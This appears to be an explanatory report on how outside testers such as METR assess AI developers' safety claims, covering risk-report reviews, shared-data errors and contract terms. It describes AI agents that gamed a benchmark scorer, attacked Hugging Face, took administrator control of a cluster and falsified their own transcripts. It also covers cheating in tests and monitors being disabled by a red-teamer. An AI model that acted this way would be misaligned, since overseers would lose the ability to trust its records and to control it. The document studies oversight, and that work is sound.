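|---|---|---|
| True claims the tester agrees with | 855 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| False claims the tester agrees with | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Confidence in the claim after agreement | 93% | 99% |
| True claims the tester contradicts | 45 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| False claims the tester contradicts | 40 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Confidence in the claim after a contrary report | 53% | 33% |

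Even when the test is lenient, a contrary report lowers the reader's confidence from 90% to 53%, because a tester rarely contradicts a true claim. With the strict test, confidence falls to 33%. A reader can therefore reasonably take a lenient tester's disagreement very seriously while giving little weight to its agreement.

All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often METR or any other tester agrees with false claims of this kind, and the 90% is not an estimate for any particular model. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion about Mythos Preview than in its conclusion about any earlier model. In August it reported that its confidence had fallen again, partly because of early signs of possible acceleration. A reader who starts at 50% would end at 61% after agreement from the lenient test and 90% after agreement from the strict one.

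METR's testing of Mythos 5 was probably closer to the lenient case, because even the hardest tasks it ran were too easy to show the model's limits. The open-ended research tasks are a stricter test, since a model that could automate research should do well on them. Kinniment and colleagues warned in November that such capabilities are getting harder to measure. If so, outside results are becoming more likely to be consistent with a false claim, unless testers develop harder tests.

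A tester can also report that it couldn't find an upper bound, as METR did for Mythos 5, and that result may itself be evidence. Suppose the tasks would fail to give a bound for half of the models that can't automate research and for 80% of those that can. A reader who was 90% confident that the model can't automate research would then be about 85% confident. If the tasks are now too easy to bound any frontier model, the failure isn't evidence either way.

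### When both assessments use the same data

These calculations also assume that the tester and the developer make mistakes independently. If the tester works from the developer's data, one error in that data can mislead both.

Outside findings can match a developer's because both rely on the same flawed data. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context, even those that could handle a million. It reran the affected tests for Opus 4.6, and the corrections did not change any earlier decision. But a shorter context can make a model look weaker than it is, and an outsider who had received the uncorrected scores would have agreed with Anthropic in underestimating the model.

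The test that Anthropic ran without controlling the processor is another case. Anyone who relied on Anthropic's scores that spring would have used too low a figure for Mythos Preview.

Shared data can make a strict test almost as weak as a lenient one. The strict tester normally agrees with only 10% of false claims. Suppose half of all false claims come from errors in data the developer also gives the tester, and the tester agrees with those claims 95% of the time. The tester then agrees with about 53% of false claims overall, and its agreement raises the reader's confidence from 90% to 94%, instead of to the 99% it would reach with separate evidence.

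For Mythos 5.1, METR's evidence overlapped considerably with Anthropic's. Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on its staff's experience with the model, along with its benchmark index and internal measures of progress. METR received benchmark scores from Anthropic and interviewed one of its employees. METR noted that the weakness in judgement it saw in its tests matched the employee's impressions. This agreement gives some reason to trust METR's tests, but the employee's impressions add little support for Anthropic's conclusion, which already relied on what its staff had noticed. METR's most useful new evidence was the model's performance on Sunlight and the conceptual arguments.

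Staff impressions can also be wrong. Technical staff at Anthropic estimated in a survey that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. METR suspects this was too high, though it considered Anthropic's survey methods out of scope and did not examine them. If the estimate was too high, the real acceleration was smaller, which fits Anthropic's conclusion. But an overestimate would also suggest that researchers may be poor judges of how much a model helps them, and staff could equally underestimate a later model.

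METR and Anthropic could also repeat the same error across several models, because both judge a new model partly by comparing it with earlier ones. If both had underestimated Mythos Preview, they might well have underestimated Mythos 5 and its successors too. Three statements of agreement between June and September therefore shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence.

### Why an informed tester may still judge better

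METR still had reason to accept Anthropic's data. When it had little information about Mythos 5, it could not find an upper bound and asked for more information. A tester with only query access avoids the developer's mistakes but can make many others. In ten days, METR could run three tests of Mythos 5.1, which is a small sample of what a general-purpose model can do. The 212 scores covered far more, even if some were wrong.

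Some parts of the claim also can't be tested from outside. A tester with only query access can't learn who made the advances behind Mythos Preview, but one who could interview the researchers and read their records might find out. Anthropic can tell whether it trained its models for tasks like the Speedrun, while METR could only call such training plausible. The answer would change how much the model's best result means.

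METR's reports also show that a tester can use a developer's information without repeating its conclusions. METR reported an above-trend result for Mythos 5.1 and questioned the staff's productivity estimates. Anthropic again supplied nonpublic material for METR's review of the automated research section of its February risk report, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that Anthropic's judgement rested primarily on a survey of 16 employees. OpenAI likewise gave METR updated questionnaire answers for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

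The earlier calculation can show when a tester's extra information outweighs the errors it shares with the developer. Suppose a tester with only query access would agree with 60% of false claims. A tester with extra information inherits the developer's error on a quarter of the false claims and agrees with 95% of those. The information helps with the rest, so it agrees with only 20% of them. Overall, it agrees with about 39% of false claims. Its agreement raises a reader's confidence from 90% to 96%, while agreement from the tester with only query access raises it to 93%. The result could be reversed if the information were less useful or the testers shared more of the developer's errors.

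The information helps more if the tester can check it. A questionnaire answer is largely the developer's claim in another form, while logs and raw results let the tester look for mistakes. The tester could also rerun the evaluations behind a random sample of the supplied scores. If a tenth of the 212 scores for Mythos 5.1 were badly wrong, a random sample of 20 would have almost a 90% chance of including at least one of them.

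A tester who interviews only one person, particularly someone the developer chose, could easily miss a minority view. In Anthropic's survey of 18 people about Mythos Preview, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four others thought it had a 50% chance of doing so with three more months of work on its harness. Testers would do better to choose interviewees from a staff list and ask to speak to people who disagree with the official conclusion.

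The tester can also give its conclusion twice, first from its own evidence and then with the developer's information added. METR came close to this for Mythos 5. It reported that its own tests gave no upper bound and that Anthropic's additional evidence supported METR's view of the trend. For Mythos 5.1, it distinguished between its sources but based its conclusions on all of them together, so readers can't tell what METR would have concluded from its three tests alone.

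## Reviewing the developer's safety process

METR and Anthropic agreed that Claude Mythos 5 probably couldn't replace Anthropic's researchers, but this didn't show whether Anthropic had reasoned well or reported its evidence correctly. A developer can be right about a model for bad reasons, or reason well from tests that it ran badly or reported selectively. Judging a developer's safety process therefore requires examining its reasoning, testing and reporting as well as the model.

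### Three questions and the evidence they need

A reviewer can ask three separate questions about a developer's safety claim:

1. What can the model do?
2. Does the developer's argument support its conclusion?
3. Did the developer do what it says it did?

Testing a model shows only what the model can do. Suppose a developer states three things in a system card: the model failed a hacking test in all 50 runs, a monitor was running throughout the model's internal use, and the head of safety saw the results before approving the release. If an outsider reruns the hacking test and the model fails again, the outsider learns something about the model's hacking ability, but not whether a model that fails this test could still help a real attacker. The outsider also can't tell whether the developer left out ten runs in which the model succeeded, whether the monitor was running, or whether the head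 of safety saw the results.

To judge the argument, a reviewer needs the full version, including any passages the developer removed before publication, and enough of the evidence to see whether it supports each step. To check what the developer did, the reviewer needs records from the time:

- *Internal documents*, such as test plans, memos and minutes, can show what the developer meant to test and who knew the results when the company made its decision.
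- *Raw transcripts* show what the model did in each run, so the reviewer can check the developer's scoring.
- *Logs* show how many runs took place and whether a safeguard was on.
- *Interviews* can reveal disagreements and shortcuts that nobody wrote down, although employees may forget things or protect their colleagues.

The reviewer also has to know how the developer chose what to hand over, because even genuine transcripts can give a false picture if the developer picked which ones to share.

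### Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the argument, which had four steps:

1. Opus 4.6 could not easily take over the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
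2. It was therefore not close to fully automating AI research.
3. AI research was the field Anthropic understood best, and could serve as an early sign of automation in other fields.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field was therefore very low.

By then, models scored too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for the tests to rule anything out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%.

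An employee who put the chance at one in a thousand and one who put it at 49% would both have ticked that box. As METR pointed out, even a unanimous result would have left the risk anywhere between zero and 50%, and that is a weak basis for calling it very low.

Three participants initially answered that a replacement was likely within three months, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR objected that following up only the alarming answers could bias the result, because people may find it harder to defend such an answer in conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries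 of the conversations.

The wording of the survey may have pushed answers in the same direction. Employees read in its opening line that Anthropic would use it to rule the next level of its safety scale in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Based on its randomised trials of software developers, METR also doubts that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work.

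Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review of the risk report, and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic later added an analysis of how staff used the model, results from its capability index, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR could also use material from an earlier review of Opus 4.6. METR thought the extra information made it more likely that the risk was low, but didn't establish that the risk was very low.

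The extra information also revealed an error. One of the five employees had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic believed this person had been answering a different question, and counted the missing answer as a no. The correct result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one had not given an answer. The error was small and didn't change METR's overall view, but neither testing Opus 4.6 nor carefully reading the published report could have revealed it.

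METR had two larger objections to the reasoning. The first was that AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it. Progress might accelerate enormously if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, and people chose only the overall direction. The second was that Anthropic had not explicitly argued that automation of AI research would be an early sign of automation elsewhere. METR thought this assumption was probably true, but did not investigate it closely because it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

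METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. It agreed because of its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had automated any field of research. This view was reasonable in May, but Anthropic released the model in February, and a developer can't justify a release with evidence from the months that follow it.

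METR published two versions of its review on 8 May. The original covers the risk report as Anthropic wrote it, and the updated version accounts for two corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would state that one employee had never directly answered, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements to match the survey's wording. METR's larger objections appear in both versions.

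Anthropic's later methods moved partly toward what METR had recommended. METR wanted larger surveys, neutral wording, an answer such as "below 1%", and other evidence that might give earlier warning, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency. It sent Anthropic its list of objections on 25 March. Anthropic's April survey about Claude Mythos Preview was hardly larger, with 18 people, but Anthropic published the five less reassuring answers. By September, it was also using its capability index and internal measures of progress. Anthropic may have made these changes for reasons unrelated to METR's recommendations.

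The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, had the authority to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but did not, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Two reviews of sabotage risk

Anthropic has also written reports on whether a model's own misaligned actions could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by quietly weakening safety research or tampering with the training data of its successor. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first, written as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later take on. METR reviewed that report and the one that followed for Opus 4.6.

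| | Pilot report, 2025 | Opus 4.6 report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Routes to catastrophe considered | Nine | Eight |
| Nonpublic evidence METR received | The full report, an internal review, sample data from alignment tests, answers to a checklist, interviews with staff | The full report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions |
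| METR's view of the risk | Very low | Very low but not negligible |
| METR's main objections | The model might pursue misaligned goals without spelling them out in its reasoning | The model might recognise tests, and the evidence set no firm limit on its abilities |
| Effect of Anthropic's revisions | Significant issues fell from 6 to 3, and minor ones from 17 to 9 | METR dropped 2 significant and 6 minor issues |

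METR agreed with the conclusions of both Anthropic sabotage risk reports but had less confidence in the second report's argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed or mostly agreed with all of Anthropic's key claims. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) expressed uncertainty about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios without analysing in depth whether the model recognised them as artificial. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. In its own time-horizon tests, METR had found cheating in 19 runs by Opus 4.6 and five by Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

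METR (2026) again relied partly on the model's record after release, acknowledging that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic also used the survey of 16 employees in the sabotage report. In its review of that report, published in March, METR called the "0 of 16" result a slight overstatement because five people had changed their answers. METR did not learn about the missing answer until its later review of the automated-research section, when it had details of the follow-up.

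Anthropic also told METR about problems that readers of the public report could not have known about. An automated scan for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of Anthropic's training environments. Staff had then done a basic check of these by hand and found no sign that they were more worrying than the others. Anthropic had also found faults in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 had probably done worse on the test than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

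METR could give readers firmer assurance about the redactions because it had both the full and the public versions of each report. It found the redactions in the pilot report justified and correctly marked. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used for Opus 4. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR judged that publishing the five redacted passages would have some downside for Anthropic without much improving public understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside.

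METR acknowledged after the pilot that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. It asked the company whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the evidence behind it. The question is useful, but the company can only report what employees have told it.

Anthropic's revisions improve the report, but someone who reads only the final version will think that its original reasoning was stronger than it was. For both of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR published a separate review of the original version and recommended that readers use that review.

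### METR's study of four companies

For its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, METR made its own assessment instead of reviewing a developer's argument. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and explained how they used those models. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what METR examined.

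METR tested the agents' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own systems. Agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.

METR studied whether agents would misbehave by collecting incidents from public reports, its own tests and private disclosures by the companies. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

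METR also tested Anthropic's safeguards directly. One of its researchers spent weeks inside the company playing the part of a misbehaving model, with access to internal systems, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not see the researcher's notes and brainstorming, whereas they would see a model's written reasoning. If they had seen the notes, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR therefore thought the monitors would be very hard for current models to evade. In March, METR had also urged Anthropic to increase monitoring coverage of its coding agent, Claude Code, from 10% to nearly 100%.

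METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months as models improved.

The attack on the monitors is the study's strongest evidence about a developer's conduct, because METR did not have to rely on Anthropic's account of how the monitors performed. However, it covers only one company over a few weeks. METR's broader confidence in monitoring depended partly on assurances from all four companies that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, similar to the assurance it had sought from OpenAI about GPT-5.

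METR thinks that periodically studying whole companies is a more promising way to assess misalignment than reviewing single models at release. An incident less than two months after the report supported this view. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and most of them ran on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

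Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then investigated what the agents had done. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a flag. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited that way. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but some with impossible tasks noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages and turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

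The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym scored them. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they inferred from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without a break-in. They attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how to fool this check. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they generated.

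The evidence for this motive is good but not precise. The investigators had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully and thought the two motives often overlapped. The agents' situation fits the conclusion, because many were already confident that their tasks were impossible and would have had little use for a stolen solution.

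Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some raised ethical doubts, but this rarely stopped them. A search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but no agent alerted one.

### How the investigators checked OpenAI's records

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts it had selected, then about 200 more and a copy of the message board. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the transcript for only three of these. When OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

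OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, found through a simple search for agents that used the board. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the collection (the exact 95% interval for the true share is about 95% to almost 100%). Some transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity.

They discovered only on this third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had tampered with the record of a command or its output. In one case, the transcript showed a command to print "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST". All the examples they found were small, obvious experiments. Reviewers normally treat a raw transcript as the best evidence of what a model did, but they may need to compare transcripts with records that the model can't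 access.

The investigators could not verify several other things:

- **Whether OpenAI had given them everything.** They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign otherwise.
- **How the main model would behave in new tests.** An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI had deactivated it.
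- **Whether agents had altered the message board.** By 19 July, agents had gained administrator control of the cluster that hosted it, and OpenAI made its copy the next day. The investigators considered tampering unlikely.
- **Whether their AI assistant was honest.** They had far too much material to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. Sol had also supplied about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators did not catch it lying but weren't confident that they would have. It sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive.

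The investigation also did not review OpenAI's safety process. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned fixes. It also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, even though OpenAI had said publicly that agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May.

OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day, and the investigators had not seen it beforehand. It attributes the incident primarily to the internal research model. The transcripts support this, but the investigators did not check the account as a whole.

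Finding the cause of a failure would take deeper access. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. Such tests would let an outsider check a developer's explanation of a failure as well as its account of what happened.

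### Which claims about process have outsiders checked?

In a system card or risk report, a developer makes many claims about its own conduct, often implicitly. Reporting a score, for example, implies that the developer ran the test as described and did not discard a worse result.

| Process claim | Evidence that would confirm it | Whether a published review has done so |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran its tests as described | Test code and settings, raw transcripts, and a rerun of a random sample | Partly. METR compared Anthropic's survey with the published result and found an error. It learned of the faults in SHADE-Arena from Anthropic |
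| Decision-makers saw the results before they decided | Dated memos or minutes, and interviews with the people who decided | Apparently not. METR received the evidence that Anthropic had used to clear Opus 4 of one threshold, but this doesn't show who had read it, or when |
| The safeguards were active | Configuration records, monitoring logs, and live attacks by an outsider | Partly. METR attacked Anthropic's monitors. The Hugging Face investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards |
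| The developer left out no adverse result | A full list of planned and completed tests, random checks against server logs, and confidential interviews | Only in a narrow sense. METR and Redwood showed that the transcripts from one incident were nearly complete |
| The redactions hide nothing that undermines the conclusion | The full and public versions side by side | Yes, for both of Anthropic's sabotage reports |

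The claim about decision-makers should be one of the easiest to check. A tester could ask for the document the company's leaders received, see whether it included the worst results, and interview the person who approved the release. The gpt-oss reviewers knew which of their recommendations OpenAI had adopted, but that alone would not have shown them what its leaders read before the release.

Omitted results are harder to find, because the reviewer doesn't know what to ask for. The method that exposed the gaps in OpenAI's transcripts could help. A reviewer would draw test runs at random from the server logs and try to trace each one to a reported result. Suppose a developer ran 400 tests and left out 20. A random sample of 50 would have about a 94% chance of including at least one of the missing tests. The developer might have a good reason for leaving it out, such as a broken task, but would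 have to explain it. The check works only if the logs are complete and the people who ran the tests can't edit them. An embedded evaluator would be better placed than a visitor to verify both conditions.

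## Securing the tester's independence

An embedded evaluator can check a developer's logs only with the developer's permission. The developer usually also decides how long the evaluator stays, what it may see and which findings it may publish. These terms can influence a report even if nobody asks the evaluator to change its conclusion, so readers need to know them before deciding how far to trust the result.

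### Who chooses the tester

Developers currently choose their own testers. Experts quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* consider this a threat to independence. Even a developer that isn't looking for a lenient tester may choose one whose methods it already likes, and the public will never learn what a less familiar tester would have found.

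Testers also have little power to negotiate. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". If a tester rejects the terms, the developer can ask another organisation or release the model without an outside test.

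METR disclosed in one report that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, they worried that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. According to Reuters, they said this worry affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their findings, and their admission doesn't show that they softened a conclusion. Other testers presumably feel the same pressure without disclosing it.

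### What OpenAI's contracts allow a tester to publish

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One agreement allows the tester to use its results in non-commercial research publications only if it discloses no confidential information without advance written permission and OpenAI approves the publication in writing.

The definition of confidential information makes these conditions stricter than they first appear. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date, and anything the tester created or discovered by using that model. The same applies to unreleased versions and snapshots of a released model.

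Before a launch, then, all of a tester's results from the new model are confidential, and the tester needs OpenAI's permission to warn the public about a dangerous one. After the launch, this part of the definition no longer covers results from the released version. It still covers results from an early snapshot or a helpful-only model, because the public never receives those versions. Tests of helpful-only models are often the best evidence of what a model can do, so OpenAI keeps control over some of the most important findings even after the launch.

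Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement and all of a tester's work for OpenAI confidential. A tester might therefore need permission even to tell readers which restrictions it had accepted. OpenAI has eased that problem by publishing the excerpts.

A third excerpt is less restrictive. It ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and allows researchers to publish non-commercial results from the public version of a model. But it names the parties differently, so it probably comes from a different agreement, and a tester can't assume its own contract includes these exceptions.

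OpenAI gives reasonable grounds for these terms. Confidentiality agreements let it share information it would otherwise withhold, and it says it reviews reports to protect that information and correct factual errors. A tester may well have misunderstood a setting or used a faulty checkpoint. OpenAI names several reports that testers published after such a review, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on the earlier o1. It has also included unfavourable findings in its own system cards, such as AISI's results on GPT-6 Astra's out-of-scope attacks.

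However, the excerpts don't limit OpenAI to objections about accuracy or confidentiality. They also set no deadline for approval, so OpenAI could delay a report until after the launch without refusing it. A tester could ask for a contract that lists the permitted objections and treats the report as approved if OpenAI doesn't reply within, say, ten business days.

### How a veto can make a clean report worthless

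Critics of such terms fear that the public will see the reassuring reports and never hear about the others. OpenAI's list of published reports can't show whether this happens, because it doesn't include any that OpenAI refused.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model might have a serious fault. Each tester has a 50% chance of finding the fault if it exists, and never reports one that doesn't exist. The developer hires five testers and publishes a single report that found nothing, if there is one. When the model has the fault, the chance that at least one tester misses it is

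$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$$

The developer will therefore almost always have a clean report to publish. The table shows how much this changes the value of a clean report to a reader who was already 90% confident that the model didn't have the fault.

| What happened | Chance of this if the model has the fault | Reader's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The developer hired one tester, which found nothing | 50% | 95% |
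| The developer hired five testers, and all five found nothing | 3% | 99.7% |
| The developer hired five testers and published one clean report | 97% | 90% |

In the last case, the reader learns almost nothing from the report. It may look identical to the report in the first case, so the reader has to know how many testers the developer hired to tell them apart. The calculation assumes that the testers' mistakes are independent. Nobody outside the companies knows how often developers actually block reports.

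AI developers could publish a list of the outside assessments they have commissioned, much as medical researchers register trials before they begin. The list would give the tester and subject of each assessment and would be published before any results came in, so readers could ask about assessments that never produced a report. It needn't reveal anything confidential about the model.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

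In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. One of the two people said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

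Both companies partly disputed this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information but was not seeking to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

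Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Anthropic's staff may share information with METR's six embedded employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They may not share customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

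CNA describes these as the terms for the highest of three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrowly scoped investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which the evaluator can contest | None |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

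The difference between tiers affects what readers can conclude from a favourable review. If METR publishes one, readers know that it could also have published an unfavourable one. They don't know this about SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, because it can publish only what Anthropic approves. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom once the review is complete.

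The most troublesome exclusion is probably model architecture. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work with its competitors, but Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Architecture can affect safety directly. For example, METR relies heavily on models' written reasoning, and a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. If METR asks about this and Anthropic declines to answer, METR should disclose the refusal in its report.

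METR has accepted restrictions in return. Even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work. METR already sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, *How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

Developers have reason to worry about leaks. METR reported in an August 2026 notice in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen a key for accessing public models and had later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes no sensitive information was accessed in either incident.

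Some safeguards that companies have discussed would harm the evaluations. Reuters reports one idea to have company employees observe embedded teams as they work, which could make confidential staff interviews impossible. Another would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. This would make leaks less likely, but qualified evaluators are scarce, and someone who has seen inside several companies can better recognise an unusually weak safeguard. Using separate teams within one organisation, as METR does, is a more reasonable compromise.

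The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Outsiders will be better able to judge how well METR's agreement with Anthropic works when METR publishes something that Anthropic dislikes. By 23 November, METR had posted reviews of two chapters in Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment and one on automated research, but in its list of posts it didn't identify either review as a finding of the embedded team.

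OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other organisations date from 16 November. In September, OpenAI had said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. It had also said that assessors should control their findings. Readers can judge the first reports under the agreements against these recommendations.

### What the tester can say about missing evidence

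If a tester can't describe a piece of evidence, it can often still tell readers that the evidence exists. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR tries to mark each place where nonpublic evidence informed its conclusions. Readers can then see which conclusions they would have to take on trust.

For its study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which nonpublic evidence METR could disclose in the public version, but METR says they had no editorial control. This arrangement lets a company protect sensitive facts without controlling the conclusions the tester draws from them. A company could still weaken the public case for an unwelcome conclusion by withholding the facts behind it, so the tester should at least be free to say that it has evidence it couldn't disclose.

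Edits to the wording can be harder to detect than redactions. Readers can see that a marked redaction removed something, but they can't easily tell that a warning was moved from the first page to the tenth or lost a strong adjective. After OpenAI gave feedback on the Hugging Face report, METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. This may well be true, and some of the edits probably improved the report.

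A tester could deal with this by recording and dating its main conclusions before the developer sees the draft. It could then publish any that changed and explain why. If the reason is confidential, the tester can still tell readers that it changed the conclusion after the developer's review.

### Who pays for the work

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models, and some of them decline. It says payment never depends on the results. This rules out the most direct conflict of interest, in which a tester earns more by reporting that a model is safe, but the tester may still hope for another contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in an interview with CNBC (2026) whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after it published an unfavourable report.

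Testers disagree about whether to take developers' money. METR accepts none and also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR says its funders include the Audacious Project, several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and AISI. It earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

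METR can afford this policy better than it used to. It received roughly $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, a figure CNBC reports from METR's tax filing. Commitments may cover several years, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but METR is now much less likely to need a developer's money. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

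METR uses large numbers of free tokens from AI companies for its evaluations, research and engineering. A developer that stopped supplying them would raise METR's costs. It could do more damage by withdrawing access to its unreleased models, which METR can't buy elsewhere. Donations make METR financially independent of developers, but it still depends on them for this access.

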